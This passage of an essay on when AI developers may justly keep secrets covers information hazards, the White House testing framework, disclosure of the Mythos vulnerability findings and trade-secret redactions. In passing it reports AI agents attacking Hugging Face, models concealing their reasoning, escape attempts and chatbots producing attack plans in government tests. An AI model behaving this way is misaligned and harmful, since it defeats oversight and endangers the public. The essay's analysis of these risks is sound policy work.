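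Bernard Williams mocked this outlook as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that manages people without explaining itself to them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They argue that if consequences determine what is right, an act can be right even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly, because doing it and praising it in public have separate consequences. They think this also explains why we disapprove of some acts that consequentialism permits, since the disapproval may do good even when the act was right.

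A consequentialist probably cannot rule out every deep secret in advance. But that conclusion concerns which acts are right, and a trustee's rules have to allow for the chance that he is wrong about that. One reason for stopping Daniel from buying the trust's house is that he is badly placed to judge his own offer. A steward is badly placed in the same way to decide whether the public is better off not knowing about the steward's own failures. Consequentialists can support a rule of openness on these grounds, because preventing many selfish secrets may be worth losing a few benevolent ones.

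Deep secrets are also hard to keep in large organisations. Sidgwick imagined a few enlightened people acting discreetly, but a government department or AI company has thousands of staff, some of whom resign and talk. Once people discover a policy of denying that secrets exist, they have reason to doubt every later denial, including the true ones, so the bank depositors would panic when reassured.

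In the remaining cases, admitting that the secret exists is itself dangerous, and the encryption example may be one of them. A steward can then publish the rule and hide each use of it. American agencies, for example, sometimes discover flaws in common software and keep quiet so that they can exploit them against foreign targets. In 2017 the White House published the procedure by which officials decide whether to tell the software's maker. The public can therefore know that the government keeps some flaws secret, and how it is supposed to choose them, without learning of any particular flaw. A steward who does this keeps most of the benefit that Sidgwick wanted and gives up only secret policies, which a body claiming to act as a trustee should not have.

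Officials can also reveal the existence of a secret more often than they tend to assume. In December 2026, after talks with AI companies, the White House repeated its assessment that the companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Most people can't check the assessment, but they know about the discoveries and can ask who assessed them.

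### The White House testing framework

The American government's rules for testing advanced AI are a harder case because the main secret is the rules themselves. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. "Trusted partners" would also get access before the general public. The order set up no licensing system (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). In early August the White House said it had finished the detailed framework, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

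In September the framework was still unpublished. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether they had taken part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the scheme mattered more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department had given Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. Officials later let one return, at first only for trusted partners whom they did not name. The memorandum also pointed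 out that the order classified only the method for deciding which models to cover.

The first 132 pages the government produced were almost entirely blank, as screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not release any part of them. No report of the framework's release had appeared by early December.

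The refusal did make the secret shallower, because agencies that withhold records in a FOIA case usually have to give the court an index describing each record and the reason for keeping it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index in this case. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early, and it says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. For the scheme's legal basis, officials pointed to a draft executive order, which they withheld under an exemption that covers internal deliberation, presidential communications and lawyers' advice.

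| Part of the scheme | What the public knows | Risk of publishing more |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Advanced models whose developers keep them closed; the exact method is classified | Some, since a developer could aim just below the threshold |
| Test questions and methods | Almost nothing | High, for attackers and for developers who would train models to pass |
| Trusted partners | That officials have approved some | Moderate for names, since thieves could target them; low for the criteria |
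| Legal authority | The published order | Very low |
| Results | What companies choose to say | High for details; low for the number of reviews and their outcomes |

The White House says that national security tests could contain classified information, which is a reasonable ground for hiding them. But TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a spokesperson also said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark is not a reason to withhold anything in particular. It is also hard to reconcile with the October letter, in which officials invoked the FOIA exemption for classified material to withhold all seven pages. They may have classified the document later, or only parts of it may be classified, in which case the rest should be easier to release.

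Secrecy also keeps the framework from the wrong people. An examiner hides the exam from the candidates, but here the main companies under review have seen at least the rules, while their smaller competitors and the public have not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

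The White House could say that it has met Kant's test, since it announced openly that it would not publish. But Kant warned about this case, where a power is strong enough to declare its policy without fear of resistance. Thompson's requirement is more demanding, and the framework fails it. Citizens know that a secret exists, but they can't sensibly debate whether it should be kept without knowing the criteria or the legal basis. They learned most of what they know about its outline from a lawsuit.

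Another federal body, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has set a better example. It secretly tested whether four popular chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack, and reported on 18 November that all four had done so within 12 hours. It withheld the prompts, the recipes and the name of the model in each scenario, and said it did so for safety, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. It also published enough about its method for readers to see the test's limits. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the auditors agreed with Anthropic that they had run too few trials to compare the models.

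By contrast, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to anonymous former officials cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some people quoted there hope the closer connection will bring the centre more influence and money, but the public now sees less of the tests and none of the rules.

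The stakes would rise if testing became compulsory. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency, and developers could generally release a model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. What a company may sell would then depend on secret criteria.

A judge in the FOIA case could read the seven pages privately, as the judge in *Breakspear* read the father's letter, and order the release of whatever is harmless. Congress could also examine them for the public. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that they have promised wide-ranging investigations into technology companies and the administration. A committee that read the framework in private could at least tell voters whether any of it needs to be secret.

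## Which information about AI is dangerous to publish

A judge or committee reading the White House framework in private would need a way to tell which parts could do harm if published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is the usual starting point. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm.

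This definition is too broad to justify secrecy on its own. Bostrom's catalogue includes spoilers and embarrassment, and he points out that a criminal faces an information hazard if the police may learn where he is. By the same logic, news of a failed safety test is a hazard to the model's developer. "Hazardous information" here therefore means true information that would help someone cause serious harm if it spread.

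Bostrom also classifies dangerous information by its form. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard, because a skilled person may be able to work out the details. Pointing out an especially potent possibility, even one already in print, creates an attention hazard, because it helps an attacker choose among countless options. Redaction removes data but does much less to reduce idea and attention hazards. If a developer blanks out a chapter on one kind of attack, readers still learn which kind the developer was worried about.

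### Five things a steward may hold

An AI steward's files contain several kinds of hazardous information, and a good reason for withholding one may not apply to another.

| Information | Who could misuse it | Who could use it for defence | What the public loses by not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of causing harm | Criminals, terrorists and states that lack the expertise | A fairly small group of specialists, such as vaccine researchers | Little, if people know that the steward has them |
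| Weaknesses in the steward's own security | Thieves, spies and AI agents trying to get out | The steward's staff and companies with similar systems | Evidence of whether the steward is careful |
| Model weights | People who can run a model but could not afford to train it | Independent researchers and security teams | Tests of the model that do not need the steward's permission |
| The fact that a capability exists | Rivals and attackers, who learn that the goal is achievable | Anyone who has to prepare for it | The chance to prepare or object |
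| Results of safety tests | Attackers looking for the safeguards that fail | Other developers, regulators and customers | The main check on the steward's claims |

It is easiest to justify withholding methods of causing harm, because defenders rarely need them in full. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) notes that a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

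A weakness in the steward's security is dangerous only until someone repairs it. Once engineers have fixed the one that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, describing it mostly helps other companies look for the same mistake. An attacker could still use the description against a company that hasn't looked, so the steward should warn likely victims before publishing it.

A model's weights, a very long list of numbers, are dangerous because people can run them, not because anyone learns much by reading them. Someone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can no longer watch what he does or cut him off. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that weights are most useful to people who lack the money to train a model themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and a scientific insight helps experts who had almost made the discovery on their own. A developer judging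 how dangerous a release is must therefore ask which of these groups it fears.

The existence of a capability is harder to classify. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, as with the nuclear bomb. But this is also the information the public needs most, and a developer may not be able to hide it from rivals for long. On 26 November 2026 Business Standard reported, citing Axios, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their strongest internal models might become too capable to release safely. Axios' sources said that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If employees are telling reporters this, competitors have probably heard it too, and a developer that withholds official confirmation is mainly keeping everyone else uninformed.

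Test results usually mix information that is dangerous to publish with information that isn't. The prompts that got past a model's safeguards are close to a method of causing harm. A steward can withhold the prompts and publish how often the safeguards failed, much as the Government Accountability Office did with its chatbot tests.

### The case for withholding and three objections

The basic case for withholding information is that publication cannot be undone, while a steward that withholds something now can still publish it later. A single reader with the skill and intent to misuse the information may also be enough to cause a disaster. Maya has a right to know that Daniel paid for an alarm in the rented house, but he would not print the alarm code in his annual accounts.

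One objection to secrecy is that misusers will find the information anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession" and agree that it weakens the case for secrecy, since an attacker may make the same discovery or get it from another attacker. But they warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A rich state with its own AI researchers may gain nothing from a paper, and a bored teenager may not understand it. Publication matters most, they say, to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who could use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Even if China or Russia could work something out, a criminal gang might not be able to.

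Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the argument, often made by researchers, that another group will publish soon anyway, because every group could use it to excuse itself. They would have a researcher ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice while the field still has a choice, but it is less useful once a rival has published, because a steward then protects nobody by withholding the same information.

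OpenAI faced this objection in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Borrowing a term from computer security, it described the staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November.

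Computer security is also where the second objection, that defenders need the information, is most convincing. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the program's maker in private and sets a date for publishing the details. The date is usually 90 days after discovery. If the maker releases a fix (a patch) sooner, it is usually about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. The initial secrecy protects users, while the deadline pushes the maker to fix a flaw it might otherwise ignore for years.

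Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing flaws works for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Other fields lack these conditions. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only full remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

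Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI often resembles the locks more than the software. In one case they cite, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no programmer can patch. Software that detects artificial voices would help only if someone monitored many ordinary calls. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector, particularly if the detector is freely available. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research that could be misused will do more harm than good to security.

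The argument dates from 2020, when people worried mainly about fake text and voices. In 2026, some of the most urgent worries are about AI that finds flaws in ordinary software, which its makers can patch. Defenders therefore have a stronger claim to information about those flaws than the argument implies, and a weaker claim to a description of a new pathogen that has no vaccine.

The third objection is that secrecy hides mistakes. If a steward withholds its safety tests, outsiders can't spot bad assumptions or other errors in them. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves say that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which is necessary for holding them to account. Clumsy secrecy can also increase the danger, because an adversary may infer that what the steward is hiding is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer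 that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

This objection is the hardest to answer because showing that a document is dangerous doesn't rule out that it is also full of mistakes. A steward can reduce the problem by publishing what happened and withholding only how to repeat it. Where the two can't be separated, someone independent of the steward has to read the whole document.

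### Locking down the laboratories

Some people think AI companies are already far too open. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to decide the military balance between states within years, and thought the leading laboratories guarded it no better than ordinary technology companies guard their products. Foreign spies could steal a model's weights or the training methods. He considered the methods even more important at that stage, because a state that had them could train its own models. He wanted isolated data centres, strict vetting of staff and much tighter limits on who knew what, and he warned that such security takes years to build.

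Bostrom's discussion of military research supports part of this. A country that develops new weapons also produces blueprints for its enemies to steal, so in a war "we battle our own inventions". But unlike Aschenbrenner, he concludes that a country already well ahead may be safer slowing down if secrets leak faster as its lead grows.

The argument for tighter secrecy is strong for weights and training methods. Knowing how a company made training more efficient would do little to help ordinary citizens protect themselves or hold the company to account, but it could help a hostile government a great deal. Most of what Aschenbrenner proposed would also do the public no harm, since vetting engineers or isolating data centres does not hide incidents from anyone.

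The risk of helping foreign governments is a much weaker reason to withhold incident reports, safety policies or test results. A foreign intelligence service gains little from learning that OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face. When a company bars researchers from discussing their work with other teams, they can't warn those teams about a shared flaw. Safety discoveries may also never reach competitors whose models have the same problem.

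### A simple publication rule

These considerations can be combined in a rough rule. A steward should publish when

D + A > (1 − p)H

D is the value of publication to defenders, A is its value to people overseeing the steward, H is the harm that misusers would do with the information, and p is the chance that they would get it without publication. Publishing adds no harm if they would get it anyway, so the expected harm it adds is (1 − p)H.

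Suppose D is 30, A is 20 and H is 100, all on the same invented scale. If p is 0.2, publishing adds an expected 80 units of harm for 50 units of benefit, and the steward should withhold. If p is 0.7, the added harm falls to 30 and the steward should publish. The answer changes at p = 0.5. A steward and its critics could therefore agree about every benefit and harm and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what attackers already know.

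The rule treats publication as a single act, although a steward can tell different people at different times. Suppose it first warns defenders in private, which achieves 25 of the 30 units of defensive value. Telling everyone else would then add only 5 units for defence and 20 for oversight. With p at 0.2, this added benefit of 25 is below the 80 units of added harm, so the steward should wait. If the defenders repair most of the vulnerable systems, H might fall to 20. The added harm would then be 0.8 × 20, or 16, which is less than 25, so the steward should publish. This is the reasoning behind time-limited disclosure of software flaws.

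The rule leaves out other things that matter. Defenders may also find the information without help, in which case D is too high. Publication has benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, which Shevlane and Dafoe set aside. Adding up units lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, but a better-informed public debate doesn't compensate a hospital for stolen records. If H includes a small chance of a catastrophe, an average may also understate how much caution is reasonable, because people can't learn from a mistake that kills them.

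The steward usually chooses the numbers as well. It has a reason to set A low, because A is the value of checking on the steward, and a reason to set H high, because it wants to protect its trade secrets. The rule is therefore more useful to an outsider questioning a decision than to a steward defending one. The outsider can ask for the estimate of p and the evidence behind it.

### The bird flu papers

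Biologists had to decide whether to publish dangerous research in 2011. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered a form of the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent one to *Nature*.

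In December 2011 a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The following month, leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work. The board's proposal depended on giving the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody devised a workable way to do this. Experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because knowing the mutations could help countries notice a dangerous strain in the wild.

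In March the board examined revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The pause in research lasted until January 2013.

In the rule's terms, the board had raised its estimate of D and lowered its estimate of H. Fouchier had clarified, for example, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. His critics could reply that the virus might behave differently in people, and six members of the board were still unconvinced. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but this is weak evidence that publishing was right, because a policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe will usually look safe in hindsight.

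The dispute also shows the importance of being able to share information with some people and not others. The board's first proposal was probably the best on paper, but it failed because nobody could carry it out. By then, the experiments were also complete, and many people had read the manuscripts. A review before the work began could have considered whether to create the information at all.

### Claude Mythos Preview

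On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to use the model and said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

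Anthropic withheld the model but disclosed that it existed. It also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before done so for a model it wasn't selling. Attackers could learn from the disclosure what AI could now do, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, but thousands of companies could also learn that they needed to hurry their repairs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If so, hiding the capability would have delayed attackers only briefly, and companies would have lost the warning.

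*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled the flaws themselves. Over 99% of them were still unpatched, so the company gave details of only a few. For many of the rest, it published a hash of its report on the flaw, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody can practically work out the report from the hash, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different hash. Readers can therefore check that the report matches the earlier hash once Anthropic publishes it, which the company promised to do within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

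Hashes let Anthropic keep a finding secret without asking for complete trust. They prevent the company from quietly rewriting the finding, but they do not prove that it was serious or even real, or when Anthropic made it. Anthropic says the dates in its public ledger of hashes come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. An outsider needs an old copy of the ledger to check a date.

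#### Whom Anthropic told first

Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it. The order in which officials found out is less certain. At launch, Anthropic said it was in "ongoing discussions" with the American government about the model's abilities. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* describes a call about AI safety that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held with the heads of large technology companies about a week before the launch. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), a company official later said that Anthropic had briefed CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

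Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the industry, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that "No regulator was notified in advance." This is hard to reconcile with discussions that were already under way at the launch, unless she meant a regulator with the power to stop Anthropic, and none existed. Her broader complaint is fair, since one company decided what the danger was, who would help contain it and what everyone else would hear. She also pointed out that unauthorised users gained access to the model within weeks.

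A briefing is also less useful than access. Two weeks after the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, could not use the model, while more than 40 companies and other organisations could. By July the agency was using it to check government software, according to three unnamed people cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

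In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Until then, large technology companies and a bank had received most of the defensive value.

#### The promised reports and the critics

Anthropic published its first *Project Glasswing* (2026) report on 22 May, after 45 days, half the time it had allowed itself. The report gave totals and a few examples instead of full details. Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had separately reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

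Security experts had mixed reactions to the decision. In April, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called it in many respects the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, but complained that the public had been given very little to judge it by. A harsher post on the blog in June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), objected to the company's "trust us" attitude and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had some outside support on that point. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. But this was not a controlled comparison, and outsiders without access to Mythos could not run one.

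About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 26,153 claimed findings in the ledger, of which makers had fixed 202, or 0.8%. That percentage is unfairly low because many of the findings were candidates that no person had yet reviewed. VulnCheck made a more damaging criticism in June, when it noticed that ten findings were still secret after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline had passed. The deadline does little to reassure anyone if Anthropic can miss it without explanation.

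On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a Mythos-level model. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Here too, outsiders needed test results to tell whether the safeguards had been nearly ready on 2 June or the company had relaxed its standard.

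The original decision was still reasonable. Defenders could use the model at once, attackers did not yet have an equivalent, and Anthropic told the public that the danger existed. The reasons for secrecy were strongest for unpatched flaws and weakest for evidence about the model's performance. Anthropic could have let independent testers compare that performance with that of its rivals' models.

The bigger difficulty is that AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, about one in eight. If it publishes the rest when their deadlines expire, it will give attackers a list of flaws they can exploit. If it keeps extending the deadlines, careless maintainers will have less reason to hurry. It could instead pay for more repairs, and publish the number and age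 of the overdue flaws without naming the software until a patch exists.

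## When withholding is loyal and when it serves the steward

A trustee can betray his beneficiaries by disclosing too much. If Daniel is selling the rented house and lets a buyer learn the lowest price he would accept, the buyer will offer only that, and the children will get less from the sale. An AI steward that publishes an unpatched software flaw can similarly harm the people it claims to serve. Loyalty sometimes requires secrecy, so withholding information does not by itself prove that a steward was disloyal.

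But suppose the buyer is Daniel's business partner, and Daniel hides the price from Maya because she would see that it was too low. The figure is the same, but now he is keeping it from the person he is supposed to protect, for his own benefit. A loyal trustee who has to keep a secret from outsiders can normally show it to someone acting for the beneficiaries, such as Maya's accountant or a judge, while a trustee who is concealing something has a reason to avoid them too.

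### Four motives behind one redaction

A steward may withhold information to prevent harm, to protect somebody else's confidence, to keep a commercial advantage, or to avoid blame and regulation.

Protecting a confidence is often loyal. A hospital that lets a developer study its records has not agreed to have them published in a safety report. But a developer can also create the confidentiality obligation that it later cites as a reason to withhold. Martinez, in a comment for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its own trade secrets but does not mention those of its suppliers. A developer bound by a non-disclosure agreement may therefore have to argue that some other law requires the redaction. She advises companies to write exceptions for safety disclosures into their contracts. Each time a developer signs another contract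 without such an exception, it has a weaker excuse for withholding safety information.

The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack (2025) allows redactions only when they are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding blame is not on this or any other list of permitted reasons, so someone who wants to hide a mistake has to cite a reason that is, and can often do so truthfully.

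Suppose a contractor finds that users can get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. The prompts are dangerous, the contractor's agreement is confidential, the testing method took a year to develop, and the result shows that the company released the model too early. Each of these facts gives the company a motive for secrecy. If it blacks out the whole passage, it serves all four motives but has to mention only the danger.

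Some real redactions are mixed in a milder way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has read unredacted versions of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. In a pilot review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five more redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, though one of these was only commercially sensitive. METR thought the label on the fifth, "public safety", should have been "public safety and operational security". METR concluded that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. But two of the labels were slightly wrong, and only someone who had read the passages could have noticed.

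In *Eclairs Group v JKX Oil & Gas* (2015), directors had a power meant for finding out who owned the company's shares, and used it to stop some shareholders from voting. The UK Supreme Court held that this was improper. Lord Sumption suggested judging mixed motives by asking whether the directors would have done the same without the improper purpose, though other judges left that test open.

For a redaction, the equivalent test is whether the developer would have removed the passage if the result had been flattering. Outsiders can sometimes check this. If a company publishes its safeguards' success rate when it is 99% but withholds it as dangerous when it is 70%, danger is probably not the only reason for withholding it. The lower figure does help attackers more, but the company could publish it after fixing the safeguards.

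### Trade secrets and the mission

A developer can make a serious case that its commercial secrets serve the public. A careful company can influence how AI develops only while it is one of the leading developers. Staying there costs billions of dollars, and many of the customers and investors who provide that money would leave if rivals could copy the company's methods. Keeping those methods secret therefore protects the revenue that the company's mission depends on.

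AI developers depend on secrecy more than most companies do. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a new model architecture. Trade-secret law protects both, but only until the secret becomes public. Competitors can also imitate a model cheaply by training another one on its answers, so a developer has reason to be careful about even small disclosures.

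This is a good argument for keeping a training method secret, but it works just as well for anything else the company might want to hide. News of a failed safety test would also drive away customers, reducing the company's revenue and influence. A steward that accepts the argument without limits can justify hiding anything embarrassing by claiming that disclosure would harm humanity.

Trust law addresses this conflict of interest by barring Daniel from buying the children's house on his own judgement, even if the sale would help them. An AI developer has a comparable conflict. Investors and employees hold about three-quarters of OpenAI's business, according to the ownership figures given earlier, so most of what a trade secret earns goes to them rather than to the public.

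Commercial secrecy can be loyal, but when it hides information about danger, someone without a stake in the company should approve it. Two attorneys general allowed OpenAI to have investors, much as a deed may allow a trustee to charge fees. That permission justifies making a profit, but not letting the company decide alone which facts about danger to hide for profit. OpenAI also promised California that its directors will consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, which arguably includes whether to publish a safety test.

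### A public-interest exception

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, proposed a legal limit on commercial secrecy. He published the article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, two weeks before California enacted SB 53. He examined that bill and similar ones in New York, Michigan and Illinois, all of which let developers make any redactions they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, even if these made a safety plan incomprehensible.

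A trade secret is roughly any information a company keeps secret and that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Even the fact that a model has a certain capability could qualify. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test, which a rival could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully black out the entire procedure, so readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

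He would forbid trade-secret redactions of anything "necessary to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks", or about how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact such information on other grounds, such as public safety, and the law could explicitly exempt model weights. Developers would submit their redactions to the state attorney general with reasons. If the attorney general objected to one, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to tell the public what it needed to know.

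One objection is that companies will invest less in better safety tests if they have to give them away. This may be true of a few expensive methods, and a state could pay for those. The objection is weaker for most tests, because a developer needs them anyway to find out whether its own model is safe. Hattingh concedes that his exception might not change what companies withhold unless there is a procedure for contesting redactions, since each company would apply the exception to itself.

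SB 53 as enacted contains no such exception. It does require a developer to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as possible without defeating the redaction's purpose, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

#### Taking property

Developers in the United States also have a constitutional objection. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. As Hattingh explains, the agency could not publish data submitted while the government was promising secrecy, because the company had reasonably relied on that promise, but it could publish data submitted after the promise ended.

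Lower courts have sometimes protected companies that never received a promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. According to Musser, the two judges in the majority had different reasons. One thought publishing a secret is automatically a taking because it destroys the secret's whole value. The other applied a looser test, based on how much value the owner lost and what the owner could reasonably expect.

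Elon Musk's company xAI is now using the same argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. The company said the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

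Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance is ruinous. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the argument, from a brief supporting more openness, that such laws can disrupt the companies' monopoly on information about how their systems work. But AB 2013 requires only summaries, so a defeat for xAI would not settle whether a state can compel a company to publish a genuine secret, as Hattingh's exception would sometimes do.

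Musser suggests several ways for legislators to reduce the risk. They can require information as a condition of a licence without promising to keep it secret, though some scholars think this would be an unconstitutional condition. Legislators can let companies claim compensation through arbitration, as the pesticide law did. States also have more freedom to regulate property when protecting public health or responding to an emergency.

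Hattingh warns that laws protecting every trade secret may lead companies to expect that protection permanently, which would make a stricter law harder to defend later. Sokhansanj thinks SB 53's right to redact makes a takings claim less likely. Both may be right, in which case the right to redact helps California defend SB 53 now but would make it harder to defend a stricter law in the future.

The constitutional objection limits what a government may force a steward to disclose without compensation, but it gives the steward no reason not to publish voluntarily. It is also an awkward argument for a company that says it holds AI for humanity, because the company has to insist that the information is its private property.

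### Six conditions for loyal secrecy

The following conditions would help separate loyal secrecy from concealment:

1. The purpose of the secrecy serves the beneficiaries.
2. No less restrictive means would work about as well.
3. The steward admits that it is withholding something.
4. It keeps a complete record.
5. Someone independent can check the decision.
6. The secrecy has an expiry date or a date for review.

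A condition based on trust law binds trustees. It applies to a developer only by analogy, unless a statute requires the same thing.

The need for a proper purpose comes directly from trust law, which lets trustees use their powers only for the purposes for which they hold them. A steward can nearly always name some benefit to humanity, but the condition becomes more demanding if the steward must also say what harm publication would cause, to whom and how. For example, an inspector can check a claim that 300 hospitals have not yet installed a patch, while "to protect the public" is too vague to check.

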